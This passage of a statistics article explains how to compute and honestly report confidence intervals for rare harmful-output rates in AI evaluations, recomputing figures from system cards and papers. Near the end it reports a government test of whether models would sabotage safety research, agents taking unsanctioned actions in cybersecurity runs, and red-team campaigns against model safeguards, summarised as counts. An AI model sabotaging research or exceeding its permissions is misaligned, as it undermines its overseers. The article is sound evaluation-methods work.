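One harmful output may be enough to delay a release, so a team may plan up to 1,000 trials and stop at the first harmful output. The number of trials is then random, but the usual central interval remains valid. If a harmful output occurs, the interval can miss the true rate by being entirely above or entirely below it.

- Its lower end is the rate at which n trials have a 2.5% chance of at least one event. This exceeds the true rate only if the event came so early that, at the true rate, an event by trial n had a chance below 2.5%. Fewer than 2.5% of runs have such an early event.
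- Its upper end is the rate at which n trials have a 2.5% chance of at most one event. This is below the true rate only if, at the true rate, the first n − 1 trials had a chance below 2.5% of passing without an event. Fewer than 2.5% of runs stay clean for that long.

A run that reaches trial 1,000 without an event belongs to the second case, so the misses still total at most 5%. The one-sided upper limit is valid for the same reason.

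*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) gives the exact interval for runs that continue until a set number of events. If a run stops at its first event, on trial 400, the exact interval is 0.006% to 0.92%. The usual interval has the same lower end, but its upper end is 1.4%, which is higher than it needs to be.

The Feldman-Cousins interval's coverage can fall below 95% when a team stops at the first event. Its lower end after one event uses the full 5% allowance for misses, which leaves none for upper ends that are too low. At a true rate of 0.31%, 4.5% of runs reach trial 1,000 without an event and report an upper end slightly below the true rate. Another 4.8% have an event in the first 16 trials and report a lower end above the true rate. Coverage is therefore 90.7%, so a team that plans to stop at the first event should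 choose the central interval.

### Extending an unwelcome run

A team that extends its run because it dislikes the result has a more serious problem. Suppose it needs an upper limit below 0.1% and extends a failed run of 3,000 trials to 4,750, then to 6,300 and 7,760, where one, two and three events still pass. A model whose true rate is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing each test alone, but a higher chance of passing at least one:

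| Extensions allowed | Chance of passing | Coverage of the 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 89.3% |

Later extensions add less to the chance that the limit falls below the true rate, because the new count shares most of its trials with the old one. But if the team keeps extending the run indefinitely, this will eventually happen, although it may take an enormous number of trials.

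*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that teams routinely stop model evaluations early because they pay for each query, the provider withdraws the model, or they have seen interim results. If the provider withdraws the model for reasons unrelated to the counts, the team can treat the completed trials as if it had planned to run that number. But if the interim counts influence the decision to stop, the ordinary coverage guarantee no longer applies.

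A team that expects to need one extension can divide its error allowance in advance, a method called α-spending. With 2.5% for each of two tests, it could pass the model after 3,700 trials with no events or after 5,600 with at most one. The total chance of wrongly passing a model whose true rate is at the target is then at most 5%. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) points out that each test becomes weaker and that the team can run only the few it planned.

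### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence lets the team look at the count as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes without losing coverage. *Universal Inference* (2019) defines it as an infinite sequence of confidence intervals that are all valid simultaneously. At the 95% level, at least 95% of evaluations produce a sequence in which the interval after every trial contains the true rate. The idea goes back at least to work by Darling and Robbins in 1967, according to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018).

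One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a bettor for every possible rate p, an image that *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) uses to explain e-values:

1. The bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against p on each trial, at odds that are fair if p is the true rate.
2. If p is the true rate, the bettor's expected money stays at one unit, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20.
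3. The team rules out p once its bettor has reached 20 units, and the interval consists of the remaining rates.

The bettor assigned to the true rate reaches 20 units in at most 5% of evaluations. The bettor's money at any moment is the e-value.

The length of the interval depends on how the bettor bets. Suppose the bettor spreads the stake evenly over all alternative rates between 0 and 1. After N trials without an event, the bettor against p has 1 / [(N + 1)(1 − p)^N] units. Setting this equal to 1/α gives:

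upper limit ≈ ln((N + 1)/α) / N

For 1,000 trials, the numerator is 9.9 instead of 3.0, so the team reports an upper limit of about 0.99% instead of 0.30%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the team would need about 12,400 trials with no harmful outputs instead of 3,000.

A team that expects to see no events can get a much lower upper end by placing half of the stake on a rate of exactly zero. That half grows fastest while no events occur and is lost entirely at the first one. The table compares the upper ends at the 95% level, as expected counts in 1,000 trials.

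| Method | No events | One event |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided limit, fixed number of trials | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Central interval, fixed number of trials | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Confidence sequence, stake spread evenly | 9.9 | 12.4 |
| Confidence sequence, half the stake on zero | 3.7 | 13.1 |

With half the stake on zero, the betting interval allows stopping at any time, and its upper end after a clean run is no higher than that of a central interval. After the first event, its upper end is more than twice as high. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a simpler construction for a different kind of average, dividing α over all possible stopping points in ever smaller portions. With a portion of α/(n(n + 1)) after trial n, the limit for 1,000 clean trials would be 1.7%, so the betting approach is clearly better here.

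### Confidence levels chosen afterwards

A team can also choose its confidence level after seeing the count. Suppose it runs 5,350 trials and wants to state that the rate is below 0.1%. It reports the highest of the three usual levels at which the one-sided upper limit is below 0.1%: 99% after no events, 95% after one and 90% after two. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, these counts occur in 0.5%, 2.5% and 6.8% of evaluations.

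All three statements are then wrong, and the team makes one of them in 9.8% of evaluations. A team that had fixed its level at 95% would be wrong in 3.0% of evaluations. The mixed procedure's coverage cannot fall below 90%, the lowest level the team might use, because a one-sided limit at a higher level is always looser. But a reader who sees "99% confidence" has no reason to suspect that the team might have used 90%.

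*Choosing alpha post hoc* (Hemerik and Koning, 2024) measures the damage by dividing the error rate by the claimed α and averaging over all results. With a level fixed beforehand, the average is at most 1. In the example it is 0.5/1 + 2.5/5 + 6.8/10, or about 1.7. In the paper's own example, a researcher claims a 0.5% error level when the data allow it and 5% otherwise, and the average is 1.9. If the researcher can choose any level up to a fixed maximum, the average is infinite.

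E-values keep this average at or below 1 no matter how the team chooses its confidence level. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2023) shows that p-values with this property are exactly the reciprocals of e-values. The bettors above can therefore supply the limits. With half the stake on zero, a clean run gives an upper limit of about 3.7/N at 95% confidence and 5.3/N at 99%, and the team may pick either after seeing the result.

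Under this guarantee, a miss at a claimed 99% counts as 100, a miss at 95% counts as 20, and the average over all evaluations is at most 1. This is different from coverage, and Chugg and colleagues stress that a reader should not expect 95% of such intervals to contain the true value if the level depends on the data. They present the method as a complement to ordinary intervals. Their versions rely on large samples, so the exact betting limits are safer for zero or a few events. Most teams need neither, because they can fix the level at 95%.

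### Definitions and thresholds chosen afterwards

Changing what counts as harmful after seeing the results can reduce coverage more than changing the confidence level. Suppose a grader scores severity from 1 to 5, and the team planned to count scores of 3 or more. In 1,000 trials, the model is expected to produce 5 outputs that score 3 or more, but only 1 that scores 5. If any outputs score 3 or more, the team raises the threshold until the count is zero and reports an interval of 0 to 0.31%. If the count is above zero even at the highest threshold, the team reports the count at the planned threshold.

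The count at a score of 5 is zero in 37% of evaluations. The team then reports a clean result, although the true rate of harm under the planned definition is 0.5%. Only 0.7% of evaluations would have been clean under that definition. If readers take the reported result to refer to the planned definition, coverage is about 62%.

The upper limit can still be correct for the narrower harm. On a fixed scale, each threshold includes everything above it, so a count of zero at a low threshold means a count of zero at every higher one. The chance of reporting zero at any threshold whose expected count exceeds 3.00 is therefore at most 5%. A team that states its new threshold clearly has made a valid claim about a less important quantity. The 5% bound no longer holds if the team rewrites the definition around the outputs it has seen, because it can then exclude every event and always report zero.

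Small changes in how failure is defined can greatly change the measured failure rate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the rates were particularly sensitive to the boundary between a safe, coherent answer and a failure to refuse. The paper recommends separately auditing outputs close to that boundary.

Researchers can also choose the unit of counting after seeing the results. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tests an automated evaluator for false alarms and finds none in 20 components, which gives a 95% upper limit of 13.9%. Dividing the same results more finely gives none in 54 and a limit of 5.4%. The paper had fixed its tolerance at 20% beforehand and treats the finer count as descriptive. If the tolerance had been 10%, the evaluator would have passed only under the finer count.

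If a team finds a real flaw in its definition of a harmful output, it should publish the count under the old definition and apply the new one to fresh trials. Pre-registering the definition and the grader version makes any later change visible.

### How much coverage each choice can cost

The table ranks the choices by their coverage in the worked examples, which all use a nominal level of 95%. The first row is the simple switch between an upper limit and a central interval, which can lower coverage by at most 2.5 percentage points.

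| Choice made after seeing results | Example | Coverage | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit or central interval | Upper limit after zero or one event | 92.7% | 92.5% |
| Stopping at the first event, with a Feldman-Cousins interval | Cap of 1,000 trials | 90.7% | About 90.5% |
| Confidence level | 90%, 95% or 99% | 90.2% | 90% |
| Extending the run | Up to three extensions | 89.3% | 0%, without a cap |
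| Repeating a batch | Up to five tries | 77.5% | 0%, without a cap |
| Severity threshold | Raised until the count is zero | 62%, for the planned definition | 0% |
| Treating separate intervals as a joint claim | 20 independent categories | 36%, for all 20 together | 0%, with enough categories |
| Publishing only categories with events | Expected count below 0.051 | 0%, among published intervals | 0% |

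The percentages in the last two rows measure something different from those in the other rows, so the exact order depends on which claim a reader relies on. This hardly affects priorities, because the gap between the top and bottom rows is so large. A team that avoids switching but hides its clean categories or failed batches still has some of the largest problems in the table, even though it has fixed one of the smallest. Publishing every category and batch requires no new statistical method, so it should come before any refinement of the interval.

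## Checking a published harmful-output rate

A reader can recompute the interval for a published rate in a few minutes if the report gives the number of harmful outputs and the number of trials. Recent papers, government evaluations and system cards (developers' reports of a model's test results) often leave out one or both. Even then, the published figures usually narrow the range of possible true rates.

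### The procedure

1. Find the exact number of events, k. If the report gives only a percentage and N, multiply them and check that a whole number fits.
2. Find N for that particular result, not for the whole report. If N is missing, a percentage above zero still sets a minimum. A rate of 0.02%, for example, needs about 4,000 trials or more, because one event in a smaller run would round to a higher figure.
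3. Check what counts as one trial (an output, a prompt, a conversation or a whole red-teaming campaign) and whether k and N use the same unit.
4. Look for the grader's false-alarm and detection rates, and for a human review of the flags.
5. Identify the interval method and the confidence level.
6. Look for a dated plan that fixes the method for every count. A clean run with an upper limit is not in itself evidence of switching.
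7. Note what is missing, such as categories, earlier batches or excluded outputs.
8. Recompute the result as a one-sided limit, a Feldman-Cousins interval and a central interval. If N is unknown, do this for several plausible values.

If an evaluation found no harmful outputs, readers can often identify the method from the upper limit. At the 95% level, the limit multiplied by N is about 3.00 for a one-sided limit, 3.09 for a Feldman-Cousins interval and 3.69 for a central interval.

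### Clean runs on public benchmarks

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, Bandana Kaur audits eight evaluation suites, including AdvBench with 520 prompts and SafetyBench with 2,100. For runs with no harmful outputs, Kaur gives 95% upper limits of 0.57% for AdvBench and 0.14% for SafetyBench. Multiplying each limit by the number of prompts gives a value close to 3.00, so the limits are one-sided. Both are calculated for a hypothetical clean run and don't report any model's performance. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so its limit applies to wrong answers rather than harmful text.

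The table recomputes both limits at the 95% level and adds two results with events.

| Events | One-sided upper limit | Feldman-Cousins interval | Central interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 520 | 0.57% | 0 to 0.59% | 0 to 0.71% |
| 1 of 520 | 0.91% | 0.010% to 0.99% | 0.005% to 1.07% |
| 0 of 2,100 | 0.143% | 0 to 0.147% | 0 to 0.176% |
| 4 of 328 | 2.77% | 0.42% to 2.98% | 0.33% to 3.09% |

Suppose a laboratory reported an upper limit of 0.57% after a clean run on AdvBench but would have reported the central interval after one or more harmful outputs. This is the 0-only rule. With 520 independent prompts, its coverage falls to 93.9% for true rates just above 0.57% and stays below 95% up to about 0.67%. With 2,100 prompts, coverage is below 95% for true rates from 0.143% to about 0.165%. A laboratory that had committed to central intervals would have to report an upper limit of 0.71% after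 a clean run of 520 prompts, or 0.176% after a clean run of 2,100.

The last row comes from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal, and Kaur gives the two-sided interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Kaur's paper therefore contains both one-sided limits for zero events and a two-sided interval for four. A laboratory that copied both examples into its own procedure would be switching. The examples don't show that anyone has switched, because the runs with zero events are hypothetical, the Claude 2 count comes from another organisation, and Kaur's methods section gives both formulas for zero events.

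The four events in the Claude 2 result are prompts, although Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and scored all 1,640. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The interval of 0.33% to 3.09% is for the share of prompts flagged, so it doesn't measure how often users would receive a harmful response.

Kaur checked nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a binary harm rate. None of the nine gave enough information to account for related prompts. The paper offers a reporting template with 22 fields, including the trial unit, the number of generations per prompt and an upper bound. The template is meant for runs with no harmful outputs and has no separate field for the grader's error rates, so a team also needs to record those rates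 and the interval it would have reported if a harmful output had occurred.

The choice of interval matters less here than the size of the suite. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, so a run with no harmful outputs would put the one-sided upper limit below 1%. The suites provide little evidence about rarer harms. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful outputs is 77% as likely at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely helps to distinguish those rates.

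Benchmark prompts also differ from ordinary use. Kaur found that they scored 0.18 against each other on one measure of text similarity, but only 0.057 against real user queries. Real attacks might resemble the benchmark prompts more closely, but the comparison did not include any.

### No events at one temperature and four at another

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They compare two values of temperature, which controls how random the model's outputs are. They observed no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

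They used 99% Clopper-Pearson intervals for both results. They call the bound for zero events "one-sided", which could suggest a switch, but their equation still allows a probability of at most α/2 that the upper end falls below the true rate. The bound is therefore the upper end of the ordinary central interval, and both results follow the same rule.

The text gives no final number of samples for this comparison, so a reader can recompute the limits only as expected counts. The table uses the Poisson approximation at the 99% level.

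| Events | One-sided upper limit | Feldman-Cousins interval | Central interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.61 | 0 to 4.74 | 0 to 5.30 |
| 4 | 11.60 | 0.82 to 12.23 | 0.67 to 12.59 |

With 1,000 samples, for example, the central intervals would be 0 to 0.53% and 0.07% to 1.26%. They overlap, so the two counts alone do not show that the higher temperature is more dangerous.

The paper's other experiments use 95% intervals, and readers can work out the number of samples from the printed limits. For one prompt to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the upper limits after no harmful answers are 0.247, 0.264 and 0.284. The central formula gives these values for 13, 12 and 11 answers if the results are truncated to three decimals instead of rounded. The one-sided formula doesn't give 0.247 or 0.264 for any whole number of answers, which confirms that the paper used the central formula.

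These samples are tiny because Nazeri and colleagues limited each method to 1,000 generated tokens (words or word fragments) in total. With no events in 12 answers, the one-sided limit is 22.1%, the Feldman-Cousins interval ends at 23.6% and the central interval ends at 26.5%. All three upper limits are too high to tell us much about a rare harm.

The paper's main contribution is a different kind of lower bound. An algorithm searches for harmful answers the model could generate and adds up their exact probabilities. For one prompt to Phi-4 at a temperature of 1.0, the total was about 3 in 100 trillion, while sampling gave a lower bound of zero. The new bound needs no confidence level, but it depends on the paper's definition of harm, which for this prompt was a list of three chemical names.

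### Percentages without sample sizes

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests in tests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. The harmless rate was 94.67% (± 0.73%) without a system prompt. With the system prompt used on Claude.ai, it was 99.53% (± 0.08%), or a harmful rate of 0.47%.

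The sections on harmful requests and child safety give neither N nor the interval method for these single-turn rates, and refer readers to an earlier system card for the general methodology. They do give the size of one multi-turn test, on influence operations, which has 160 conversations (10 for each of 16 scenarios). They give no error rates for the grader, but Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative and notes that many flagged responses discouraged drug use. Some of the 5.33% counted as harmful without a system prompt may therefore be false alarms.

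The sample sizes appear to differ between models, judging by the error bars. Claude Opus 5 had a harmful rate of 3.66% with an error bar of ± 0.16%, less than a quarter as wide as the bar for Fable 5.1. If both bars were calculated with the same formula, Opus 5's result would come from about 15 times as many independent trials. Anthropic pools two reasoning settings for some models, but that would only about double the number of trials.

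The child safety results are closer to the rare-event case. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% (± 0.15%) of harmful requests, so the error bar extends past 100%. Several other models have a result of 100% with no error bar. A Wald interval would produce both features, but readers cannot confirm that one was used because the method is not described.

If 99.90% is a simple share of responses, one harmful response can round to 0.10% only if there were at least 953 responses. One harmful response in 953 gives a central interval of 0.003% to 0.58%, while ten in 10,000 give 0.05% to 0.18%. If the error bar is a 95% Wald interval for independent responses, the published figures are consistent with two harmful responses in about 1,900. The central interval would then be 0.01% to 0.38%, whereas the printed error bar implies −0.05% to 0.25%.

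For the models with a result of 100%, the upper end depends entirely on N. The table assumes no events and independent trials.

| Trials | One-sided upper limit | Feldman-Cousins upper end | Central upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.02% | 3.62% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.62% | 0.74% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.31% | 0.37% |
| 5,000 | 0.060% | 0.062% | 0.074% |

The limit changes by a factor of about 50 between 100 and 5,000 trials, but by at most about 23% depending on which interval is used. Publishing the number of trials would therefore help readers far more than changing the interval.

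These sections show no sign of switching between upper limits and two-sided intervals. The tests ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so the results don't measure how often harmful outputs occur in deployment.

### Red-team campaigns and agent runs

The same system card gives clear counts for an external test. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, used an automated attacker to seek information on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. The attacker obtained useful information for none of the harmful queries and two of the dual-use ones. Anthropic gives no intervals for these results, so the table adds 95% intervals.

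| Events | One-sided upper limit | Feldman-Cousins interval | Central interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 2.95% | 0 to 3.02% | 0 to 3.62% |
| 2 of 100 | 6.16% | 0.36% to 6.6% | 0.24% to 7.04% |

A trial here is one query that the attacker pursued, possibly over several messages. The intervals estimate this attacker's success rate on similar queries, provided the queries are independent. They do not apply to single messages from ordinary users.

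Two other external tests involved many more requests but provide no usable N. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to break Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests, but did not obtain a working exploit with Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and was unable to produce output that could be turned into a weapon.

A red-teamer adapts each request to the previous answers, so dividing 3.00 by 6,500 to get an upper limit of 0.046% would be meaningless, and Anthropic does not do it. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred such requests has completed only one trial. For a second independent trial, another person would have to start again without knowledge of the first attempt.

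At least four of the tasks Trajectory Labs worked on produced a possible break. If each task were a trial and there were only four, the upper limit after no successes would be 53%. The upper limit can therefore range from 0.046% to 53%, depending on what counts as a trial. The number of successes also depends on whether to include four sessions in which the testers obtained an exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic does not count these as successes by Fable 5.1 alone.

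In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four AI models would sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage, but human reviewers judged the flags to be false alarms. The institute reports no confirmed sabotage by any model, but the text doesn't give the total number of trials or an interval.

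According to the caption to the sabotage results, people reviewed a subset of the flagged samples. A cautious reader should count any unreviewed flags as possible events. The grader's detection rate is also unknown, since Souly and colleagues found the grader difficult to tune without confirmed examples of sabotage. The table's limits for zero events therefore apply only if every flag was a false alarm and the grader missed nothing. The one-sided limit would then be 2.95% with 100 independent scenarios and 0.30% with 1,000.

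A second model simulates the user and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another approach, so one scenario can contain several branches. Souly and colleagues define three measures, based on the last branch, any branch or the average over all branches. For an upper limit on how often a scenario leads to sabotage, a reader should treat each scenario as one trial and count it as an event if any branch contains sabotage. Counting every branch as a separate trial would make N too large.

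A published rate can depend heavily on whether it counts actions or runs. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) describes later cybersecurity tests by the same institute, in which AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. The share of runs with a violation was 10/122, or 8.2%, with a 95% central interval of 4.0% to 14.6% if the runs were independent and comparable. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 15.6%, which overstates that share because some runs had more than one violation.

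### Interval methods in current use

The normal approximation is still common in recent AI evaluations, as Bowyer and colleagues note, and some evaluations use bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results. When every result is zero, the normal interval shrinks to a single point at zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the ordinary bootstrap and t-based intervals do the same. Some methods based on the known range of the data keep a positive width.

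Exact binomial methods are also in use. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes C3LLM, which samples multi-turn conversations and calculates Clopper-Pearson lower and upper bounds for the probability of a catastrophic response. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a one-sided test of whether a model's success rate is below a threshold chosen in advance. Longjohn and colleagues use Bayesian intervals instead.

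*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to resist harmful requests spread over several messages. It provides much of the information that the system card lacks, including N for each test suite, the interval method and the name of the grader. On one suite, one of the paper's models was safe in 99.2% (± 0.9%) of 500 conversations, so four were unsafe.

The ± notation is misleading in an otherwise good report. Ma and colleagues used a Wilson interval, which is not centred on the observed share, but they print only half its width. A reader who adds and subtracts 0.9 percentage points gets an unsafe rate of −0.1% to 1.7%. The Wilson interval is 0.31% to 2.04%, and the central interval is 0.22% to 2.04%. Printing both ends would avoid this.

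A narrow interval can also give false confidence in a grader. On one of their suites, one automated grader rated the untrained Llama model safe in 54.5% of conversations, and another rated it safe in 85.3%. The error bar around the first figure is only 4.3 points because it covers random sampling error, not disagreement about what counts as harmful.

A preprint search and a web search in December 2026 found no AI evaluation that reports Feldman-Cousins intervals. The searches may have missed one, but the method is clearly not standard in the field. Physicists still use it. *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches and a degeneracy index* (2026) compares it with profile-likelihood, Bayesian and other methods for counting experiments, and warns that none is guaranteed to be valid if the model of the data is wrong.

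A reader can recompute a Feldman-Cousins interval for counts with a known background using the fast algorithm in *Computation of confidence intervals for Poisson processes*, which works even when the expected background is large. For a small evaluation without false alarms, the binomial version is still better.

### Two results under one rule

Suppose a team plans 1,000 trials and commits to reporting a 95% Feldman-Cousins interval whatever the count turns out to be. Each trial uses a different prompt drawn at random from the same pool, and two people review every output the grader flags. The team has established that the reviewers almost never confirm a false alarm. It has no reliable estimate of how many harmful outputs the grader misses, so it limits its claim to harms that the grader flags and the reviewers confirm.

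If there are no events, the team can write:

> We ran 1,000 trials, each with a different prompt drawn at random from pool A, and found no confirmed harmful outputs. The 95% Feldman-Cousins interval for the rate of outputs flagged and confirmed as harmful is 0 to 0.31%. Before the run, we decided to use this method whatever the count.

If there are two, it can write:

> We ran 1,000 trials, each with a different prompt drawn at random from pool A, and found two confirmed harmful outputs. The 95% Feldman-Cousins interval for the rate of outputs both flagged and confirmed as harmful is 0.04% to 0.67%. We decided before the run to use this method whatever the count turned out to be.
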